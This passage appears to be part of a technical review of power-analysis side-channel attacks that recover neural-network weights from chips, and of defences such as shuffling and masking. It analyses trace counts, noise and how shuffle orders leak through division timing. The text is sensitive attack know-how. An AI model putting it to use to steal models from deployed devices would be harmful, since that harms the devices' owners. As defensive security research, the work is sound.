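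Many earlier attacks used random inputs, which work well enough in the first layer. To recover the deeper layers, an attacker needs thousands of suitable images. These are easy to find for a classifier of everyday objects but could be hard to find for an industrial sensor.

### Exact and approximate copies

With the HD model, the attack recovered every weight in the first layer from relatively few traces. The last layer also soon reached zero errors, perhaps because its sums contain only 128 products. Errors fell quickly in the third and fifth convolutional layers but slowly in the second and fourth, and in the fully connected layer with the longest sums, so depth was not the only factor. At 150,000 traces, some of the recovered weights in several layers were still wrong.

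Many of these errors are hard to avoid because the wrong weight produces the same partial sums as the true one for almost every image. For the same reason, they hardly change the network's answers.

The copy reached the original's accuracy with about 5,000 traces under the HD model and about 20,000 under the HW model. At 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the accuracy dropped sharply. The attack had reversed the signs of all the weights for one output of the last layer, so the copy kept misclassifying one category. Signs are hard to determine in that layer, where no input is negative. An attacker with a few labelled images per category can spot the misclassification and reverse the signs again.

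Joud and colleagues had distinguished between copying a network's performance and copying its exact behaviour, and expected the second to require precise weights. One reason to want an exact copy is to prepare adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. Qaiss and colleagues tested this use by creating such images with the recovered copies, changing each pixel by at most 5/255 of its range, and trying them on the original network.

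With 5,000 HD traces or 20,000 HW traces, images prepared with the approximate copy fooled the original network about as often as images prepared with an exact copy. They worked better than images prepared with a separate network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Deeper networks

Qaiss and colleagues repeated the noise-free attack on two widely used image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The table shows how many HD traces the attack needed for each recovered network to match the original's accuracy.

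| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

The original method failed on VGG-11 even with 40,000 traces. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, but the simulated traces covered only one fixed position. In a deep layer, the inputs at that position may be zero for almost every image. The researchers therefore changed the attack to use, for each weight, the position where its input took the most distinct values. With this change, the copy of VGG-11 was as accurate as the original.

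A weight in a fully connected layer has only one input, so the attacker has no other position to choose from. If that input is zero for every image, the weight never affects the sum, so the attack cannot recover it. This left many wrong weights in the second-to-last layer of VGG-11, but they did not reduce the accuracy because they were always multiplied by zero.

Choosing better positions also helped with ResNet-18, but the attack still failed in the second-to-last layer. Testing 35,000 candidates for each of 11 million weights against 200,000 traces required about 8 × 10¹⁶ predictions. This took about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent, and the researchers did not try more traces.

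An attacker can still use a partial copy. The best candidate's correlation stands out much less clearly in a layer where the attack fails, so the attacker can tell where to stop. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point and trained new ones to replace the rest. With more recovered layers, they needed less training data to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy, and the copy was better for preparing adversarial examples.

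### Does the effort grow linearly?

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed to recover a network grows exponentially with its number of layers, and that the number of weights has little effect. ResNet-18 has about 13% more weights than VGG-11 but needs at least ten times as many traces. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to approximately recover the second layer. The third layer needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

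The evidence for steady exponential growth in the number of traces needed is thin, because the comparison between networks rests on two measured values and one lower limit. The number quadruples from 8 to 11 layers. At that rate, a network with 21 layers would need about 2 million traces, which is consistent with the failure at 200,000. But the doubling from layer to layer inside VGG-11 cannot have continued to the end, because the eleventh layer would then have needed about 320,000 traces, and 20,000 were enough to match the accuracy of the whole network. Either the growth slows down or the last layers tolerate more errors.

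*CSI NN* claimed that the attack scales linearly with the size of the network. The claim referred to the number of correlation tests and assumed that the number of traces stays the same. *BarraCUDA* made the same assumption when it predicted that attacking more layers should not require more traces. The simulation contradicts this assumption but not the count of tests. The attacker still analyses each weight once, but each analysis has to cover more traces as the network gets deeper.

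The simulation does not rule out CSI NN's reported results. The largest floating-point network in CSI NN had four hidden layers, fewer than any network in the simulation, and the attack accepted errors of up to 0.01 in each weight. Approximate copies of shallow networks are also the easiest to recover in the simulation.

Qaiss and colleagues describe earlier attacks as demonstrations on toy examples or on at most the first two layers of larger networks. As far as they know, nobody has extracted all the layers of a trained network with realistic depth and complexity from a device. CSI NN, however, reports complete copies of two trained floating-point networks and a small convolutional one. The two accounts are compatible if CSI NN's networks do not count as realistic.

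### Do errors snowball?

Qaiss and colleagues found that small errors often disappear, although Joud and colleagues had warned that one wrong weight could cause growing errors through the rest of the network.

The researchers took one set of 576 weights in the fourth convolutional layer, changed a single weight by one ULP, and compared the later partial sums with the originals. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the sums were identical again, because the rounding that prevents the attacker from finding the exact weight also keeps the error from spreading. Errors introduced later in the sum disappeared even sooner, probably because the totals were larger by then and rounding removed more of the difference.

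Errors can also disappear between layers. If the correct sum is −0.3 and the attacker calculates −0.2, ReLU turns both into zero. Across the whole network, ReLU and batch normalization reduced the share of wrong values, while convolutional layers and max pooling increased it. Each output of a convolutional or pooling layer depends on several inputs, so one wrong input is enough to make the output wrong.

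Qaiss and colleagues doubt that an attacker could detect a wrong weight from its effect on later ones and then go back to correct it, since most small mistakes leave no trace in the later sums.

Reversed signs are large errors, and a set of them in the last layer ruined the results for a whole category. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, a reversed sign in one layer clearly lowered the correlations in the next, and the researchers used this drop to find and correct these errors. This fits the clustering of wrong signs in Joud and colleagues' simulation.

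Qaiss and colleagues changed a weight by one unit in the last place (ULP). CSI NN's rounding to the nearest 0.01 can leave an error of 0.005, or about 84,000 ULPs for a 32-bit floating-point weight between 0.5 and 1. Rounding in later additions would not remove an error that large. Joud and colleagues' warning therefore still applies to coarse guesses and wrong signs, but not to errors in the last bit.

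### Adding noise

To test how much the noise-free results depend on perfect measurements, Qaiss and colleagues added random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the traces of the eight-layer network. The table shows roughly how many traces they needed for a working copy, using one fixed position in each convolutional layer. The correlations are estimates for the correct weight, assuming the 16 bits that determine the reading are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

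| Noise σ | Estimated correlation | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 400,000 |
| 16 | 0.12 | More than 800,000 |

The number of traces only doubled when σ doubled from 4 to 8, so the results do not establish the exponential growth with noise that Qaiss and colleagues describe. The formula in the first section predicts that the number will roughly quadruple with each doubling of σ once noise dominates, which would also explain the failure at σ = 16. Choosing the best position for each weight improved the results here as well.

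The researchers based a realistic noise level on *BarraCUDA*'s measurements of a small Nvidia graphics processor. They could not calculate the noise directly from the published data, so they simulated the same experiment and adjusted σ until the results matched. The simulation used 12.24 million traces, random weights and random inputs. As in the original experiment, they calculated each prediction from the true values of all earlier weights. With σ = 850, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of 864 weights in the first layer and 76.39% of 288 in the second, consistent with the physical attack.

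They then made the task realistic while keeping the noise and the number of traces the same. They attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, using the kind of images it normally processes as inputs. At each stage, they had to rely on their own earlier guesses.

| | First layer, exact | Second layer, exact |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, earlier weights known | 85.76% | 76.39% |
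| Trained weights, earlier weights recovered | 33.9% | 1.74% |

The second-layer result corresponds to 5 weights out of 288. On the eight-layer classifier, the same noise level gave a similar result for the first layer, with 38.3% of the weights recovered exactly.

The experiment does not show which change did the most damage, because the weights, the inputs and the treatment of earlier errors all changed together. Counting only exact matches also understates how close the copy was, because a weight that is wrong only in its last bit counts as a failure. The noise-free results suggest that such errors hardly matter. Qaiss and colleagues do not report how far off the remaining weights were.

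Still, the formula from the first section suggests that noise alone makes exact recovery very difficult when σ = 850. The estimated correlation is about 0.0024, so ruling out a single unrelated guess takes about 5 million traces. Ruling out a candidate whose predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the correct ones would take about 50 million.

Microcontrollers can leak far more clearly than this. On the Cortex-M4, Fillo and colleagues measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.93 for a 32-bit product, higher than the estimate for σ = 4 in the table above, although CSI NN's attack on a convolutional network had a correlation of only about 0.1. The eight-layer classifier's weights, at about 1.1 MB, would fit in the flash memory of the Cortex-M7 board that Joud and colleagues used. The failure at σ = 850 is therefore evidence about graphics processors, and it may be possible to recover an approximate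 copy of a small network from a microcontroller.

### Limits of the simulation

The noise-free attacker has better measurements than any real one, but the simulation shows only where standard CPA fails, and a better attack may exist. The simulated attack uses one reading per weight and commits to one candidate before moving on, and the traces may contain information it does not use. Horvath and colleagues needed fewer traces when they combined the leakage from several partial sums that share a weight. A similar approach might lower the trace counts for deep networks.

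All the networks were image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Qaiss and colleagues left integer networks for later work. Integer addition does not round, so neighbouring weights would not collide in a long sum. But the data would still become less varied in deeper layers, and converting each layer's results back to 8 bits would discard more detail.

The study also does not cover attacks that don't recover each weight from its own leakage. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* uses electromagnetic measurements only to find inputs at which a ReLU switches on or off. Each input gives an equation that the neuron's weights and bias must satisfy. Earlier attacks based on these equations worked mainly on small, fully connected networks with high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit. The electromagnetic measurements let the attacker treat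 parts of a network separately, which extends the approach to convolutional networks.

Qaiss and colleagues think their current methods are unlikely to work on very large models. They point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 96 layers of a more complex type. They think better measurements and more traces would probably not be enough, and that attackers would need new techniques. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a security researcher at Binghamton University, reaches a similar conclusion on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He considers exact recovery of large networks practically impossible and thinks attackers should aim for a copy that gives the same answers. They could use side channels to find general properties, such as the signs of the weights or how many are zero, and then use these to train the copy.

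## Shuffling and masking as defences

Shuffling and masking are the main defences that researchers have tested against power analysis of neural networks. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications in every run, so the attacker does not know when the chip uses a given weight. Masking splits each value into random parts, so that no single part depends on the secret. Batina and colleagues suggested both defences in 2018 and warned that generating the random numbers for them takes substantial resources on small chips.

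### How shuffling lowers the correlation

A chip can add up a neuron's products in any order without changing the sum, apart from small rounding differences in floating point. A shuffled program picks a new random order for each run.

Suppose a neuron has n products and the attacker looks at one fixed moment in the trace. The chip handles the target product at that moment in only one run out of n. In the other runs, it handles a product of a different weight and input, which is unrelated to the attacker's prediction. The covariance between prediction and measurement therefore falls to 1/n of its former value. The spread of the readings stays about the same, so the correlation falls from ρ to ρ/n. The number of traces needed is proportional to 1/ρ² when ρ is small, so it grows by a factor of n².

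An attacker can do better by adding up the readings from all n positions in each trace. This total includes the target product's contribution in every run, wherever the product occurred. It also includes the noise from all n positions, but that is only √n times the noise at one position. As Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues (2012) explain in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, the correlation then falls by a factor of √n, so the number of traces needed grows by a factor of n instead of n².

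The table applies the basic formula from the first section to a weight with a correlation of 0.1 before shuffling.

| Positions n | Correlation at one moment | Traces | Correlation after summing | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2,750 | 0.1 | 2,750 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 136,000 | 0.038 | 19,000 |
| 16 | 0.0063 | 709,000 | 0.025 | 44,000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 28 million | 0.01 | 277,000 |
| 784 | 0.00013 | 1.7 billion | 0.0036 | 2.2 million |

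The attacker does not need to know the order in either case. Each weight has its own known input, so predictions based on the third input match only the third weight's product, no matter when the chip computes it.

*BlackJack* gives a far higher estimate because it assumes that the attacker needs a number of traces proportional to the number of possible orders, n!. At 1,000 traces a second, it estimates that recovering the 64 weights of one neuron would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years. The unprotected attack in that paper used 100 traces, so under the n² rule, shuffling 64 weights would raise the number to about 410,000, which would take about seven minutes to record at the same speed.

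The paper's experiment does not settle the matter. Without shuffling, the attack found 16 weights with 30 traces. With shuffling, it failed with 200, and the researchers report that it also failed with 1,000, but by the n² rule it would have needed about 7,700.

### Partial sums and zero inputs

Shuffling is more of an obstacle when the chip leaks only the partial sum. The attacker can't predict the sum after ten products, for example, without knowing which ten were added. Many of the attacks in earlier sections recover weights one after another from the partial sum, so they would fail in their original form.

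Shuffling the products does not change the final sum, which appears at the same time in every trace. If the attacker sets every input except one to zero, this sum is just the remaining input times its weight, plus the bias, so shuffling gives little protection. According to Puškáč and colleagues, *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (Brosch, Probst and Sigl, 2022) adds a measure to stop attackers from holding the other inputs at zero.

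Brosch, Probst and Sigl shuffled both the neurons in each layer and the multiplications in each neuron on a Cortex-M4. They estimated that attacking a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements, and concluded that attacking a commonly used network was no longer feasible in a reasonable time. This may be too optimistic. If their estimate grows with the square of the number of positions where a weight can appear, and there are 150 such positions (15 inputs for each of 10 neurons), an attacker who sums over the positions would need only about 310,000 measurements.

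Some designs save time by randomising only the starting point and then keeping the usual order. For n operations, that leaves n possible orders instead of n!, and finding the position of one operation reveals the positions of all the others. In an experiment with AES, Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that this kind of shuffling can be as easy to attack as an unprotected program.

### How the shuffle itself leaks

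Programs usually generate the random order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It starts with the list 0, 1, …, n − 1 and works backwards from the last position. At each position i, it draws a random number r, calculates

j = r mod (i + 1)

and swaps the items at positions i and j. The "mod" operation gives the remainder after division, and this division is the weak point.

*BlackJack* describes an attack on shuffling. The researchers used a Cortex-M0+, a small processor with no division circuit, so a library routine divides by repeated shifting and subtracting. The routine's running time and power use depend on the dividend and divisor. The attacker already knows the divisor, i + 1, because it counts down by one at each step. The researchers measured how long each division took and trained classifiers to identify the dividend, r, from the shape of the power trace. In their tests, the classifiers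 identified r correctly every time from a single trace, because a division lasts many clock cycles and gives many readings.

Once the attacker knows r, they can calculate j and reverse every swap, so shuffling adds no security. They cut each trace into one piece per multiplication, put the pieces back in the normal order, and run the usual attack.

The researchers designed a small circuit that chooses the order in which weights are used without dividing. It splits the weights among 16 counters, picks a counter at random, uses the weight it points to, and moves that counter forward by one. A formal verification tool found no leaks in the design, but the researchers did not build the chip. For the power measurements, they calculated the orders in advance and loaded them into an ordinary processor.

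The circuit's orders are also less random than a full shuffle. Each counter starts at a fixed weight, so a neuron's first weight comes first in one run out of 16, however many weights the neuron has. The circuit shuffles the neurons in the same way, so the first neuron's first weight comes first in one run out of 256. An attacker could recover such weights with far fewer traces than a full shuffle of the layer would require.

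### Repairing Fisher–Yates in software

A new circuit does not help chips that are already in use. Puškáč and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm so that the division no longer reveals j. For each divisor m = i + 1, the device stores two secret numbers, s and s′, chosen so that s × s′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m. Each step of the shuffle then works as follows:

1. Draw two random numbers, r and r′.
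2. Calculate t = (r × s + r′ × m) mod m. This step still uses a division, so the attacker may learn t.
3. Calculate j = (t × s′) mod m by Blakely's method, which needs no division. It builds up the product one bit at a time by doubling and adding, and subtracts m whenever the total reaches m or more.

For example, if m = 7 and s = 3, then s′ = 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. If r = 11 and r′ = 2, then t = (33 + 14) mod 7 = 5. Multiplying by s′ gives 25, and 25 mod 7 = 4, which is the same as 11 mod 7. The shuffle therefore still gets j = 4, but the division reveals only 5.

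The researchers tested the repaired shuffle on the Cortex-M4 network described earlier, with seven inputs. CPA could not recover the exponent or the mantissa of the weight 1.43 even with 50,000 traces, whereas a few hundred were enough without shuffling.

The attack still returned the correct sign. Puškáč and colleagues think this happened because most of the values in the shuffled products were positive, which favoured a positive guess. The other weight they report, 0.99, was also positive, so these results do not show whether the attack would recognise a negative weight.

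By the n² rule, shuffling seven products should multiply the number of traces needed by 49, to somewhere between 10,000 and 25,000. The attack still failed with 50,000, so the defence worked better than the rule predicts. This may be because each multiplication was done in software and took about 130 clock cycles. If that time varies with the numbers being multiplied, shuffling also changes when each multiplication starts. The researchers did not try adding up the measurements at the seven positions, and they left other ways of preparing the traces to future work.

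They also did not measure whether an attacker could still recover the order. Their argument for its security is mathematical, and it has at least two gaps:

- Multiplying by a secret number cannot hide zero. Whenever t is 0, j is also 0. The first swap alone decides which product comes last, so an attacker who can read t could keep only the runs where it is 0 at that step. In all of these runs, the last multiplication uses the first input.
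- Puškáč and colleagues calculate that guessing all the secret numbers for 20 neurons would take about 2⁴⁵ attempts, or a million years at one per second. But if the secret numbers stay the same from run to run, as this calculation assumes, an attacker could guess them one at a time. The one that controls the first swap has only eight possible values.

Blakely's method also compares and subtracts depending on secret values, much as software division does, and this could leak as well.

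### What shuffling costs

The repaired Fisher–Yates algorithm takes 2.48 times as long as the standard version to shuffle 100 items and 3.38 times as long to shuffle 1,000. This has little effect on the network's total running time, because the multiplications take much longer than the shuffle. In a two-layer network, the repair adds 4% to the running time with ordinary shuffling when each layer has 100 neurons, and 0.49% when each has 1,000. Shuffling and the repair together add between 4% and 10% to the running time of an unprotected network. The device also has to store the two lists of secret numbers, each about as long as the largest layer.

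*BlackJack* reports a much larger slowdown from software shuffling. Across seven test programs, software shuffling increased running time by between 40% and 271%, with an average of 101%. The hardware version increased running time by 0.56% on average, chip area by 2.46% and power by 3.28%. The two software results differ partly because the programs in *BlackJack* generate a new order for every neuron, while Puškáč and colleagues generate one per layer and use it for all the neurons in that layer. Different processors may also explain part of the gap.

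Reusing one shuffled order for every neuron in a layer may make that order easier to discover. If the layer has 100 neurons, the chip reads each input at the same position 100 times in one run. An attacker who knows the inputs could average the power measurements at each position and try to work out which input was used there.

### How masking works

Masking keeps the operations in their usual order but changes the numbers they act on. Before using a value a, the device draws a random number r and splits a into two shares, r and a − r. It processes the shares separately and combines the results only at the end. An attacker who knows a does not know either share, so they cannot predict the products computed from them.

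This works well for weighted sums of integers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Suppose two pixels are 200 and 50, their weights are +1 and −1, and all arithmetic wraps around at 256. The correct sum is 150. If the random masks are 230 and 17, the calculation is:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random share | 230 | 17 | 213 |
| Other share | 200 − 230 → 226 | 50 − 17 = 33 | 193 |

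Adding the two sums gives 406, which wraps around to 150. For any pixel value, the other share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so that share alone reveals nothing about the pixel value.

Floating-point numbers do not wrap around, and because they are rounded, the shares may not add up exactly to the original value. If the value a is 0.1234567 and the mask r is 1,000, a − r is about −999.8765. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.00006 apart, so adding r back gives 0.1234741. A smaller mask would preserve more digits, but then the size of a − r would reveal something about a. Masked designs therefore generally use integers or fixed-point numbers.

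Activation functions are harder to mask than sums because the device has to find the sign of a sum without adding its two shares. Binarized networks are a convenient starting point because their neurons output only the sign of the sum.

### A masked binarized accelerator

Dubey and colleagues built the first masked neural network hardware, a protected version of the binarized accelerator whose weights they had recovered by power analysis. The circuit splits each of the 784 pixels into two shares and sends the shares through the adder tree one after the other. A chain of 19 small lookup tables then computes the sign of each neuron's total, using a fresh random bit at every stage.

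The masked design leaked because its adders did not wrap around. When a pixel a and its random mask r both lie between 0 and 255, ordinary subtraction can make the share a − r negative. The share is zero or more in 98% of cases for a bright pixel of 250, but in only 4% for a dark pixel of 10. Its sign therefore reveals roughly how bright the pixel is.

The researchers kept these adders and tried to hide the sign bit instead. A circuit calculates both the bit and its opposite, and resets both to 0 before each step. One of the two then always switches to 1, so the power use should be the same whether the sign bit is 0 or 1.

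They tested the accelerator with three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CPA | Failed with 100,000 traces |
| Comparing averages for the hidden sign bit | Detected a difference after about 40,000 traces |
| Second-order attack on the activation function | Succeeded with about 3,700 traces |

A second-order attack combines the leakage of both shares. Suppose the secret is a single bit, which the device stores as two random bits that match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are 00 or 11, so the total number of 1s is either 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, the total is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so ordinary CPA fails, but the spread is larger when the secret is 0. To exploit this, the attacker subtracts the average from each reading, squares the result and correlates these squares with the predictions.

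Dubey and colleagues ran this attack to show that poor measurements were not the reason the ordinary attack failed. It also shows how little protection masking added in this setting. With the random number generator switched off, an attacker needed about 200 traces to break the same design, so masking multiplied the number of traces needed by about 18.

Masking would provide a greater benefit on a noisier device. Once noise dominates, doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces needed to attack an unmasked design but multiplies it by 16 for a design with two shares. Dubey and colleagues describe their setup as very favourable to the attacker because it had little noise.

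Masking more than doubled both the running time and the number of lookup tables:

| | Original | Masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per image | 3,192 | 7,248 | 2.3 |
| Lookup tables | 20,296 | 55,508 | 2.7 |
| Flip-flops (one-bit registers) | 18,733 | 33,290 | 1.8 |
| Memory blocks | 81 | 111 | 1.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives 2.8 for the delay and 2.3 for the area, which looks like the two figures in the wrong order.)

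### Later masked designs

The same group removed the hidden sign bit in *BoMaNet* (2020), the first network with every operation masked. It splits values bit by bit, using exclusive-or instead of subtraction, so there is no sign to leak. The design withstood tests with up to two million traces. However, adding numbers in this form takes more time and circuitry because each carry depends on both shares of several bits. Puškáč and colleagues report 3.5 times the delay and 5.9 times the area of an unprotected design.

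*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changes the network itself to use arithmetic that wraps around, which removes the original sign problem and reduces the overhead of masking. Puškáč and colleagues report that other researchers later broke this kind of design through a power leak caused by heat. *BlackJack* cites a masked accelerator by Maji and others that multiplies delay by only 1.4 and area by only 1.64, but protects only fully connected layers.

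Masking can also run in software on an ordinary processor. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) designed masked versions of the operations in a neural network. They proved that these operations are secure both individually and when combined, and supported this with experiments. The masked networks ran about two to five times slower than unmasked ones. Such proofs cover only the leakage included in their model of the chip. Real hardware can leak the secret in other ways, for example through the Hamming distance between two shares when one overwrites the other in a register.

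### Random delays and skipped operations

Other defences add less overhead but protect less. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) uses random delays to hide the running time of activation functions, because that time reveals which function a layer uses. The method was not designed to protect weights. Random delays before the multiplications would spread each multiplication over several positions in the traces, much like shuffling, but an attacker could undo this by realigning the traces if the multiplications have recognisable shapes.

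Ding and colleagues proposed randomly skipping some of the multiplications. This defence relies on the network still giving good answers when part of a sum is missing. In 2026, Casalino and colleagues showed that an attacker can break defences based on approximate calculation.

### Combining shuffling and masking

Shuffling and masking can reinforce each other. *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling* (Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of combining them for ciphers. If a program shuffles 16 operations but keeps the two shares of each value together, shuffling multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by about 16. If it shuffles the shares separately, the factor is about 16², or 256. The paper recommends using as many shares as the processor can handle efficiently, then shuffling the operations that remain. A neural network has far more independent operations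 to shuffle than a cipher, so the combination could suit it well. Puškáč and colleagues suggest testing the combination in future work.

Neither defence works without enough noise in the measurements. Azouaoui and colleagues stress that shuffling needs noise to hide the order of operations, and masking needs it to hide the individual shares. If an attacker can read both shares from a single trace, they can add them to recover the masked value. Parallel hardware produces some of this noise because many units switch at once. Small microcontrollers often do not, so a defence that performs well on a noisy chip could be much weaker on a microcontroller.
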